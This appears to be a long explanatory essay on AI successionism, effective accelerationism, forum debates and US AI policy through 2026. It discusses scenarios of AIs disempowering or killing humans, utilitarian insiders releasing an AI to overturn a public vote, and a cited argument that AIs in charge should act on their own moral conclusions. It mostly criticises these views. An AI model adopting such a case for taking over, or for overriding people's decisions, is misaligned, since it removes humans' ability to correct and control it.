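1. Even without AI, our distant descendants will have values very different from ours.
2. We would find some of those values repellent, as our ancestors would find some of ours.
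3. Most people accept this and do not try to stop their descendants from changing.
4. AIs that people make and train on human culture are descendants too.
5. So their having different values is no special reason to keep them from inheriting the future.

Robin Hanson argues that people who worry about AI's values often forget how much human values would change anyway. A medieval monk would be appalled that most people in his village today never pray, but few people think he would have been entitled to impose his religion on them.

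But human values have changed within limits. People in the past disliked pain, loved their children and enjoyed jokes, as people do now, and an AI might do none of these. Older generations have also usually had time to get used to the changes, and they died of old age rather than being killed by descendants who wanted their land. Hanson also thinks some drift in values is harmful, and has warned that modern cultures are drifting towards values that leave them with too few children to sustain themselves.

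One LessWrong reader went further than Hanson and said he felt no more attached to a human civilisation 10,000 years from now than to one of AIs. When another asked whether he would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and having a robot, the first reader answered that he would rather spend his time working on robots, though he did not think existing ones were generally superior to babies. His preference is consistent but unusual, and people who feel attached to their descendants have no obvious reason to give up that attachment.

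### Bowing out

Faggella sometimes sounds more resigned than enthusiastic. He told Sutner and Ajao that humanity would probably fade out soon after AGI arrived. He doubted that people would have much control over this, but hoped they could arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Someone could agree with all of this and still think that the end of humanity would be terrible.

Unlike Page, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue in *Human Extinction and AI* that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity to the edge of extinction, they think it might be useful to envision a successor that could preserve that value and pass it on. On this view, building a successor is a precaution, like writing a will, and someone can support it without wanting humanity to be replaced soon.

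### More of what matters

The most ambitious successionists need an argument that AI's future would be better than ours. It usually goes something like this:

1. A being's moral worth does not depend on whether it is human or biological.
2. It depends on something else, such as the capacity for experience, and AI could have far more of that than people do.
3. So a future run by AI could be much better than one run by humans.
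4. People should not stand in the way of a much better future.
5. So they should not stand in the way of AI.

Many people who want humanity to survive accept the opening premise. If a machine could suffer as a dog does, kicking it for fun would be wrong whatever it was made of. But this shows only that the machine's interests count, not that machines should replace humanity. Parents who have a second child do not have to give up the first, and the premise would be just as true if people and conscious machines lived side by side.

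In Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella illustrated "far more" by imagining a small cube of computing hardware that simulates a trillion years of bliss in about six hours, more than a quadrillion times the normal speed of experience. If something like this is possible and the cube really feels the bliss, it could experience more happiness in one afternoon than humans have in all of history.

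Nobody knows whether the cube would feel anything. According to Slashdot, the successionists' theory is that silicon and biology are just different materials for consciousness. They may be right that either material can support consciousness, but that wouldn't make every clever arrangement of silicon conscious, since not every arrangement of carbon is. We also can't find out by asking, because language models learn to describe feelings from human writing.

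Uncertainty about whether AIs would be conscious doesn't by itself defeat the argument for someone who judges choices by expected value. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a future of happy conscious AIs is worth 1,000 and a future of unconscious AIs is worth 0. If there is a 10% chance that the AIs would be conscious and happy, and they would otherwise be unconscious, handing over to them has an expected value of 100. But if there is a 5% chance that they would be happy and a 5% chance that they would be equally miserable, the expected value is 0, which is less than the value of a human future, so people should keep the future for themselves. Research that taught engineers how to build happy, conscious machines could raise the expected value of handing over to nearly 1,000. These numbers are invented, but on almost any numbers it is worth learning much more about machine consciousness before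 making an irreversible choice.

In defining a worthy successor, Faggella writes that moral value comes "subsequently", as if it followed from capability, intelligence and the ability to survive. Moral value doesn't follow from any of these. Bacteria are much better at surviving than people, and a bank can do many things that a baby can't. In Koetsier, Faggella argues that people experience much more richness than the amino acids from which life began, and that there is presumably as much room above us. That may be so, but the increase he describes is in richness of experience. If machines can have intelligence or experience without the other, we can't infer from the history of animals which one a machine will have.

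Maximising other candidates for what matters also has bad results. A critic of successionism on LessWrong gives the example of complexity. One standard definition of a text's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A page of random letters then scores higher than a page of Shakespeare, because Shakespeare's words have patterns that allow a shorter program.

The same critic imagines a "forest successionist" who offers to replace a real forest with plastic trees and drones. The replacement has more of every quality that visitors say they like, such as greenness or birdsong. The visitors would still be right to refuse, because they could not list everything they valued about the forest, and the plastic one might lack whatever they forgot. People have the same difficulty defining what is good about love or happiness, and an AI that maximised their definition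 could lose most of that good.

A reader replied that this was unfair, since anybody can see that a plastic forest is worse. He described a better one, with peaches and walnuts, trees the size of redwoods, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no ticks. He would be delighted if it existed somewhere, but he would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, because there is value in variety. His example is a good answer to anyone who thinks nothing could improve on what we have, but the value of variety is also a reason to keep humans.

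### The charge of speciesism

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that giving less weight to an animal's pain because of its species is like giving less weight to a person's pain because of race. Page applied the word more broadly, to the preference that humans should keep control of the future. Singer opposed the mistreatment of animals, but he didn't argue that humans should hand control over to them.

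The charge of prejudice is most serious where AIs already exist and can be harmed. If some of them turn out to be conscious, "they are not human" will be a poor excuse for tormenting them or working them without limit. The charge is much weaker against people who decline to build a successor. A racist employer wrongs the applicant he turns away, but if a machine is never built, nobody is in the applicant's position. Someone who takes an impersonal view can reply that a future without those happy machines is still a worse one. That view is coherent, but it also implies that a couple who decide against having a tenth child make the world worse, and hardly anyone considers such a couple prejudiced.

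Most people also think it is legitimate to care more about one's own family or community than about strangers. The philosopher Bernard Williams extended this to the species in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and he thought the right response to a human who agreed with them would be "Which side are you on?" In his view, we can side with humans because they are our own kind, without having to show that they are the best creatures in the universe.

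Racists, however, defend loyalty to their own race in much the same way. A defender of Williams can reply that loyalty has limits, and that it may permit a mother to feed her own child first but not to steal food from someone else's. Protecting humanity's existence seems well within those limits, but owning billions of conscious slaves would not be.

The LessWrong critic recommends a similar "territoriality", by which people may defend their place in the world even if somebody has proved that something else would be better. One reader objected that the same principle would allow AIs to claim the whole universe, and AI companies to keep building them. The objection fails for AIs that conquer people, because a right to defend one's own home doesn't include a right to take other people's. It is stronger if AIs gradually leave people with nothing by earning and buying more, because they would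 not have taken anything by force.

### The people who have not agreed

Sutton's wish for change to be voluntary is hard to reconcile with his advice not to resist succession. If 90% of people voted in a referendum to keep humans in charge, he would have to decide whether they were withholding consent or resisting succession.

Succession could in principle be voluntary. A LessWrong reader imagines someone decades from now who knows a compassionate and wise AI and would rather leave the future to it than have children. If everyone freely made that decision, humanity would end with nobody's rights violated. But each person can decide only for herself, and choosing succession doesn't entitle her to hand over other people's property or lives.

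Nobody asked our ancestors' consent to the Industrial Revolution, as a defender of succession might point out, and many of them suffered for it. But their children could vote, strike and pass factory laws to repair some of the damage, which would be impossible if humanity went extinct.

### Two successors

One possible successor to humanity feels nothing. It settles the galaxy, proves every theorem and composes symphonies that no one enjoys. Bostrom has compared a world of this sort to a Disneyland without children. By Verdon's measure, total intelligence, it would be an enormous success. Faggella would have to call it a disaster, because he cares about the flame of consciousness, which would have gone out. Hanson's comparison with ordinary changes in values doesn't help much to defend this outcome either, because we expect our descendants to be conscious, even if they may value strange things.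 Since the successor's victory would not matter to anyone, including the successor, this case is enough to reject any version of successionism based only on intelligence or power.

If ten trillion happy minds painlessly killed their eight billion human creators to get the Earth's metal, the resulting world would be far better than ours if only total happiness mattered. But we should compare it with a world in which the same minds left the Earth alone. They would have given up almost nothing by sparing it, since the Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the solar system's planets and receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Minds willing to commit mass murder for so little may also do it to each other, so even someone who cares only about total happiness should doubt that theirs will last.

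Successionists often describe AI as humanity's heir. Many legal systems bar a murderer from inheriting from the victim, even if he would use the money well. Successionists could adopt the same rule and call a successor that kills its makers unworthy, but worthiness would then depend on how the successor treats people, which is not part of Faggella's definition.

### Hendrycks on utilitarians

A strict utilitarian would find it harder to condemn the happy killers if there really were no room for both. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made this the central point of *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). He thinks utilitarians in AI companies are more dangerous than accelerationists because they have more influence and sound kinder.

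Hendrycks criticizes total utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce the greatest sum of well-being, no matter whose it is. Critics of the theory have long used the example of a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that utilitarians would have to give it all of them. If a unit of electricity adds 1 to human well-being and 1,000 to a machine's, then under the theory the machine should get every unit. Hendrycks fears that AIs could become real utility monsters.

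Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" in their paper "Sharing the World with Digital Minds". They discuss a compromise in which the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The AIs would give up very little, and 0.01% of a galaxy would make everyone on Earth extremely rich. Hendrycks describes this as humans living in a terrarium. He argues that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

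A simple calculation shows why Hendrycks worries. Suppose a future with humans safely in control is worth 1, and a cosmos of blissful AIs is worth 1,000. A plan with a 99% chance of leaving nobody alive and a 1% chance of the blissful cosmos has an expected value of 10, so someone who wants to maximise total value should choose it over the safe future. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to limit AI's power, and some utilitarians who see the vote as a disastrous "lock-in" responding by releasing an AI that could overturn it.

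This is a sound objection to the theory. His evidence about Anthropic's leaders is much weaker. He lists friendships, marriages and a shared house that connect them with effective altruism, and he concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction for utilitarian reasons. Effective altruists have also spent much money and effort on preventing human extinction. A utilitarian may doubt that AIs will be happy, or think that people are more likely to reach a good future if they stay in control.

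Hendrycks also suggests that once AI can do most of the research, the American government might block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" in AI companies. A government could reasonably stop anyone from secretly releasing a dangerous AI. Screening engineers for their moral philosophy is harder to justify, because a government could use that power against people who are merely concerned about animals.

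As an alternative to impartiality, Hendrycks proposes "Eigenism", on which people should give more weight to the well-being of those they are more closely connected to. This agrees with common sense about parents and children. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the paper seems to give a family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined. Another objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mostly because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners would have disliked them too. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting every intuition. But a theory that implies we should kill everyone still has a problem, and a utilitarian who wants to keep the theory should explain why it doesn't imply that.

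### Why a successionist can wait

People who want AI to succeed humanity have little reason to hurry. Bostrom's argument about settling the stars applies here too, since a century of research is a tiny fraction of the life of a civilisation that lasts a billion years, and it might greatly improve the odds of getting a good successor. Successionists also need to solve alignment, because an AI with arbitrary goals is no more likely to create happy machines than happy people.

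Faggella accepts much of this. In Koetsier, he sorts opinions about AI by goal and by method. The goals are preserving humanity as it is, enhancing it while keeping it at the centre, and "ascension" to something beyond it. The methods are strict control, international collaboration and complete openness. Faggella wants ascension through collaboration, and thinks it may make sense to stay with human enhancement for a while. He doesn't believe that going "pedal to the metal" will automatically produce a worthy successor, and he wants enough coordination to avoid an arms race.

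Some successionists could still have reasons to hurry. They might think that humanity will soon destroy itself and leave no successor, or that a temporary ban on advanced AI would become permanent. Each claim needs its own evidence, and people who want humans to keep control of the future could also cite the first as a reason to hurry. A successionist who fears a permanent ban also has to consider that the first machine able to take over might feel nothing and permanently shut out every worthier successor.

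## The dispute on rationalist and effective altruist forums

Many people who argue about acceleration write on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeared in 2022 with a name that made fun of EA's, and some writers on these forums could not tell whether its founders were serious.

### From a joke to an opponent

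One LessWrong user read the founders' notes on thermodynamics and asked whether the physics made any sense. To this user, most of the movement seemed to be jokes on Twitter. When someone on the EA Forum said they had thought e/acc was ironic, another member replied that most of its supporters were serious and thought they were the good guys.

Readers then examined the argument itself. A commenter who had studied physics pointed out that the laws of thermodynamics don't determine how fast anything happens, which is the subject of kinetics. A chemical reaction that releases its energy too fast can explode. At ordinary pressure, thermodynamics favours graphite over diamond, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. So even if the universe did favour larger civilisations, we couldn't infer from that how quickly to build one.

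Another commenter compared e/acc to a fault that alignment researchers fear in machines. Someone who wants people to thrive notices that thriving societies use a lot of energy, and starts treating energy use as a measure of success. They then forget why they chose that measure and pursue it even where it makes people worse off. The commenter expected a committed accelerationist to accept the comparison but reverse it, saying that entropy was the original goal and that humans went astray when they began to want love and friendship. That reply is consistent, but accepting it would require people to give up what they care about for a goal that nobody chose.

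The best case for e/acc on either forum came from a critic. In 2024, an essay on the EA Forum reconstructed what its author thought the more reasonable accelerationists were getting at:

1. People can judge a new technology by the general record of technology or by specific evidence about it.
2. The general record is excellent, since almost every measure of human health and well-being has improved.
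3. So anyone who thinks AI is an exception should produce specific evidence.
4. Arguments about AI risk rely instead on abstract reasoning about goals and intelligence.
5. So people should go on trusting the general record.

The author replied that technology's record is good for the people who had it, but often very bad for those who had less of it, such as colonised peoples, and worse still for other animals. A superintelligence would put humans in the position of those who had less.

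The estimated risk depends heavily on which historical record is used. Suppose there have been 1,000 major inventions and none has wiped out humanity. A standard rule for estimating the chance of disaster next time adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of trials, which gives 1 in 1,002. Now suppose that in ten meetings between a far more capable group and a weaker one, the weaker group lost control of its future eight times. The same rule gives 9 in 12, or 75%. These counts are invented, and neither record is obviously the right one for AI. But the lack of extinctions in the record of inventions is partly guaranteed, because nobody would have survived to record one.

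The fourth premise has also become weaker since 2024, because researchers can now test capable AI systems for deception and other faults.

The essay also took seriously the argument that AI development should be hurried because superintelligence might be the only thing able to protect people from the weapons they keep inventing. According to the essay, accelerationists who make this argument need to name a danger that is about as likely as misaligned AI and will probably arrive before superintelligence. Yudkowsky had once named nanotechnology as such a danger, but the war he expected did not happen.

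This author was willing to argue only with accelerationists who seemed naive, and answered those who would not mind if AI killed everyone with an obscenity. Others on the Forum had disagreed in 2023 about whether to argue at all. One commenter advised effective altruists to ignore e/acc because its arguments were unusually bad and it had no political power. Another replied that the heads of Notion and Y Combinator had already adopted the label, and that people who never heard a good counterargument might be persuaded by a bad argument.

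By September 2026, people in power were attacking the accelerationists' opponents. According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration attacked EA for promoting AI "doom", which critics called a distraction from growing public concern. Some of the movement's long-time neighbours also turned against it. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) recalls treating the rationalists as harmless for most of nearly 20 years, but now thinks they have become too big and consequential to ignore.

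### "Doomers" and "decels"

Accelerationists call themselves "e/acc" and call people who want more caution "doomers" or "decels". According to Truthdig, "decel" is short for "decelerationist" and is presumably a play on "incel", an insulting term for men who resent their lack of sexual partners.

In a February 2026 survey answered by 59 people in the existential risk field, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. "Doomer" suggests someone who is sure that everyone will die, but a person with that estimate thinks disaster is unlikely. They can still want AI to slow down, just as a passenger would refuse to board a plane with a one in four chance of crashing. Verdon has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". The two sides need to explain why their estimates differ so much, and calling someone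 a doomer doesn't help them do that.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old, resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. More than a hundred million people read his announcement within a day. In September 2026, soon after the resignation, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, responded with *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Goertzel (2026) calls Coxon a long-time "doomer" who picked his moment with the help of a practised network of effective altruists, but grants that he is a talented engineer whose fears seem heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon's resignation is less surprising than it looked, but that history doesn't show whether his fears are justified.

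Both sides complain that the other leaves its main question unanswered. Safety advocates ask what will happen if accelerationists are wrong, since nobody could undo the result. Verdon usually answers that stories of doom are fictitious and don't hold up to reasoning from first principles. Accelerationists ask who will have the power to slow development. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, compares the "EA doomsayers" to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claimed special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply. The question of who has control is fair to put to anyone who wants a pause, and also to the companies, since a handful of executives who build superintelligence would have more control over everyone's future than most regulators ever do.

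### Buterin against Alexander

Scott Alexander and Vitalik Buterin, who both fear powerful AI, debated each other in November 2026. Alexander, a psychiatrist, is probably the best-known blogger to come out of LessWrong. Buterin, who proposed accelerating defensive technology, has considered Alexander one of his heroes since he was a teenager.

They disagreed about what an employee should do if an AI company seems to be recklessly building something that could end the world. One answer is to resign at once and tell governments and the press. Alexander called this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and opposed it. He wanted to keep open what he called "plan C":

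1. The responsible companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, to get as far ahead of everyone else as possible.
2. They use their lead to make it safer.
3. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful rivals overtake them.

Buterin's reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), compares this plan to a tweet from an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted his own side to dominate. He finds Alexander's tone much wiser and more careful, but thinks the two plans are almost exactly the same, because in both the good people rush to build a dangerous technology before the bad people do. He also calls plan C the exact opposite of the moral ideas he learned from Alexander's essays in the 2010s. He says he has at most medium confidence in these views.

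A defender of Alexander could reply that the plans differ once a company wins the race, because only one of them uses the lead for safety. This difference would be important, but outsiders can't see it until the company stops, so competitors will race just as hard. The company also loses its time for safety work when rivals catch up, whether or not it has finished.

SURA also has a weakness, because if the most worried employees all leave, those who remain will be less likely to insist on using the lead for safety. But Coxon's announcement shows that a single resignation can reach a very large audience, and an employee who stays to push for caution may never get the chance to use their influence.

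### Did safety advocates speed up AI?

Buterin's complaint is a version of an older and more awkward charge that people who feared AI did a great deal to bring it about. In December 2022, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) that EA was driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems, ironically in the name of safety.

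Sam Altman said something similar as a compliment in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder connected with EA, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers left to start Anthropic, which raised $580 million in 2022, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists.

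One commenter on the EA Forum accepted the charge. They doubted that EA had done more good than harm overall, and thought that if it had done more harm, the reason was its effect on the pace of AI. They also thought the movement should never have counted a job at OpenAI or Anthropic as an effective way to do good.

The usual defence is that somebody else would have built these companies a little later and cared less about safety. Google and Facebook were already investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed. But other builders use the same excuse, and it fails for safety advocates too if they made AI arrive sooner and their research didn't make up for the lost time.

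### Relief from distress

Jan Kulveit offered a psychological explanation for some of these views in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He sets aside whether successionism is true, although he considers it false and dangerous, and asks why it spreads:

1. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic arguments that it could be disastrous.
2. Almost everyone wants to see themselves as good.
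3. Building something that may be disastrous conflicts with that, and the conflict is unpleasant.
4. Ideas that relieve an unpleasant conflict tend to spread, whether or not they are true.
5. Successionism relieves this one, because it turns the end of human rule into something heroic or inevitable.

Kulveit argues that such an ideology can form without anyone designing it, as people recombine old ideas, such as guilt about how humans treat animals or the thought that AIs are our children, until some combination catches on. AI systems can spread these ideas too. He also lists milder ways to relieve the conflict, such as believing that the risk is low or that it's better for the good guys to build advanced AI first.

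A commenter complained that the post explains away its opponents' beliefs before answering their arguments, and that someone could write almost the same post about AI safety. This objection is strong, because a person who works for a safety organisation also wants to be the hero and might find it painful to learn that AI was harmless. Kulveit replied that he had notes on how the idea of doom spreads, and agreed that he should have used several examples. Another reader thought the post was brilliant and said that people in the industry who want to replace humanity are a danger to it.

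Even a perfect explanation of why a belief is comforting would not show that the belief is false. A surgeon who finds it comforting to believe that an operation will succeed may be right.

### One family of ideas

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the quarrel is misleading. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (roughly, the hope of spreading through space and transforming it), Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism, which gives very high priority to the far future. Truthdig presents e/acc as a variant of this bundle of ideologies and says the bundle started the race to build AGI. Torres points out that Verdon and the longtermist William MacAskill both fear stagnation. Verdon has said that EA and e/acc "align on quite a few things".

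Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, also cites a *New York Times* profile that describes Dario Amodei talking enthusiastically to a friend in 2007 about Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil's vision at first horrified Torres, then persuaded them that superintelligence was inevitable. Torres later worked as a research assistant on the book's sequel, before rejecting the idea that superintelligence was inevitable.

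The transhumanist David Wood calls TESCREAL a lazy concept. In his reply, published in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, he compares the label to saying that all Scots are mean because some are. He has a good point about how people use the word. But Gebru and Torres can be right about where these movements came from even if members now disagree about nearly everything.

The TESCREAL theory doesn't explain why some of these people want to hurry toward superintelligence and others want to stop. Yudkowsky came from the Extropians' mailing list and now wants a ban on further AI development. Torres read Kurzweil and is founding an institute to oppose TESCREAL. The theory does help to explain why they all think superintelligence is the most important thing in the world.

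The German organisation AlgorithmWatch criticises both camps for a different reason. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but that talk of salvation and extinction weakens efforts to govern AI.

### Money and status

A simpler explanation is that people believe what benefits them financially. This easily fits investors who oppose regulation, but critics on both left and right now say it about effective altruists too. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) predicted that the AI companies' stock market listings would release well over $100 billion for philanthropy, and expressed concern about what the companies' employees would do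 with it.

The sums are large for individuals too. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* says that some employers offer starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares, for technical work on AI safety. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He said he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but he still saw some risk of distorted incentives. A reader of the LessWrong version asked why he would take shares at all, when his job might require him to say that a model was unsafe.

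But safety researchers have another reason to join AI companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes researchers who say that universities can't afford to train the best models and that the companies keep theirs closed, so anyone who wants to study those models has to work at one of the companies. Money also doesn't explain Coxon's resignation, which came two months before his shares would have vested. The employees who asked the government in July to prepare for slower development may have been risking money as well, though a slower race can also protect the leading companies.

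### How to tell them apart

All three explanations could account for the same facts. If people at AI companies favour succession more than other people do, the work may have changed them, the pay may have changed them, or they may have taken the job because they already held the view. They do make different predictions in other cases:

| | Relief from distress | Shared ideology | Money and status |
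|---|---|---|---|
| **When the view appears** | After people start building AI | Before they apply for the job | After they gain a stake in it |
| **Once they leave the company** | It slowly weakens | It stays the same | It changes when they sell their shares |
| **Engineers who never met these ideas** | They come up with similar ones | They think quite differently | They think whatever suits their employer |

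Researchers could test much of this by surveying new employees on their first day and again two years later, and comparing those who hold shares with those who don't. Under Kulveit's theory, the pull should also get stronger as AGI gets closer. Researchers could check that with a yearly survey, but they would have to separate the effect of AGI getting closer from that of rising share prices, because the two have been happening together.

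The Extropians provide a small test of these explanations. In 1996 the teenage Yudkowsky already wanted superintelligence built quickly, though he had no shares in an AI company and no fear of AI. The ideas he was reading explain this better than money or distress does. But he is only one case, and the people who build AI now have much more to gain and to feel bad about.

### Closeness and handover

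Williams (2026), who wants AI stopped, published another attack on EA on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead.

There is good evidence that Anthropic is close to the effective altruism (EA) movement. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects billions of dollars to reach EA as a result. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* criticises the company for playing down such links. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* that she was no expert on effective altruism, although her husband,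 Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's largest funders and joined Anthropic in 2025. Anyone who expects money from a company has a reason to go easy on it, so outsiders should want independent evidence when effective altruists vouch for Anthropic, even though their advice may still be good.

The charge about handing over the future is harder to judge. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI that would then direct the future. People can believe this without wanting humans to die out. Williams calls the view mainstream within EA and cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei denied in late November that he or Anthropic supports it, but Williams thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit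 statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise.

Support is not always enthusiastic. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an engineer at a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule over everyone. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but much better than everyone dying. He sounds more like someone who has given up than like the hero in Kulveit's theory. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks, which is a reason to treat the 30–40% figure as a rough guess.

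Some people defend handing over control to AIs. A piece in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that if AIs take charge, they should think carefully about morality and act on their conclusions, even when these depart from current practice. Its author fears that other AIs would lock in the moral beliefs of people alive today. The worry is reasonable, since every past century had moral beliefs that we are glad to be rid of. But people got rid of those beliefs by arguing with each other, and they could not overrule an AI in charge that reached a terrible conclusion.

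Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to the whole outlook. He cites a 2023 Anthropic slide describing an imagined "utopia ruled by God in a box", and Alexander's suggestion that people should ask a godlike and perfectly benevolent superintelligence to "arrange the universe as you see fit". Alexander's suggestion applies only to a superintelligence with those qualities, and few people would object to a ruler who really was perfect. But it is difficult to find out beforehand whether the machine is benevolent.

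Effective altruists can reply that the movement is much larger than its AI wing. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, points to about 340,000 lives saved through the movement's favourite health charities, and says that many members, even in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses all of EA, but it doesn't really address Williams's worry about the members with influence over AI companies.

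Zvi Mowshowitz dislikes handover as much as its other critics do, but in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) he says that the only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. He thinks the AI companies mostly know that people don't want a handover, but have no better plan and hope that something democratic will turn up. If he is right, humanists who oppose a handover also have to oppose building superintelligence, unless they can explain how people would stay in charge of it.

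## Acceleration in industry and government, 2023 to 2026

Marc Andreessen endorsed the founders of e/acc while people on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum were still debating whether it was a joke. Andreessen co-wrote the first popular web browser and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In October 2023 he published a manifesto of about 5,200 words. Many of its sentences begin with "We believe".

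### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, defends technology and free markets in general. His case for faster AI goes roughly like this:

1. Societies grow or die.
2. Growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and the first two have limits.
3. AI is a universal problem solver, so it could improve almost every other technology.
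4. It could also prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics.
5. So any slowing of AI will cost lives, and letting people die whom it could have saved is "a form of murder".

Like Yudkowsky's early argument from daily deaths, the last step counts only the deaths caused by delay. Suppose that getting AI a year earlier saves two million people but adds one in a thousand to the chance that it kills all eight billion. Hurrying would then kill eight million people on average, and by Andreessen's standard it would be murder. These numbers are invented, and he would reject the one-in-a-thousand figure. But the manifesto doesn't argue that the risk is small. It lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

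Andreessen had argued a few months earlier, in the essay "Why AI Will Save the World", that AI will not want to kill anyone because it is not alive and has no goals. But software can pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess program does when it selects moves to win the game.

He also says that comparative advantage guarantees high employment however good technology gets. The economist David Ricardo's principle is that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary is still better off operating and leaving the typing to the secretary. The principle shows that the secretary will have something to sell, but not that it will pay enough to live on, just as horses could still pull carts after the lorry was invented, but for less than the cost of their hay.

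The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that begins with the e/acc founders Beff Jezos and bayeslord and includes Nick Land further down. Andreessen borrows Land's term "techno-capital machine" and defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wants intelligence and energy to increase each other without limit, a goal close to Verdon's.

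However, Andreessen leaves out e/acc's thermodynamic argument. He wants more energy because it would make goods cheap, not because the universe tends towards using more of it. He also leaves out the idea that machines will succeed humans. Land called mankind the temporary host of capital, while Andreessen writes that all the machines "work for us" and looks forward to a human population of 50 billion or more. Someone could therefore reject everything distinctive in e/acc's founding notes and still agree with nearly all of the manifesto.

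Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one, but he soon brought it into politics. According to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires was one reason Andreessen switched his support to Donald Trump's campaign.

### Washington's policy

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025 and told officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, opens with his statement that the country must keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the plan's three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and notes that it presents AI as a race with China.

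The plan has no legal force of its own. According to a law firm's summary, *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, it directs federal agencies to remove regulations that might slow AI down. The plan also recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them, so it supports some safety work alongside deregulation.

The administration and its allies in Congress have put much of their effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were seeking support for similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December, Trump instead signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

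*Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, says that the order sets up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also restricts some federal funding, including broadband grants, for states whose rules conflict with the administration's policy, and it anticipates a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. Another law firm's summary, *President Trump takes aim at state artificial intelligence regulation with limited exceptions*, lists the subjects that would stay with the states, including child safety and the states' own use of AI.

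A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force must win its cases or Congress must act. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

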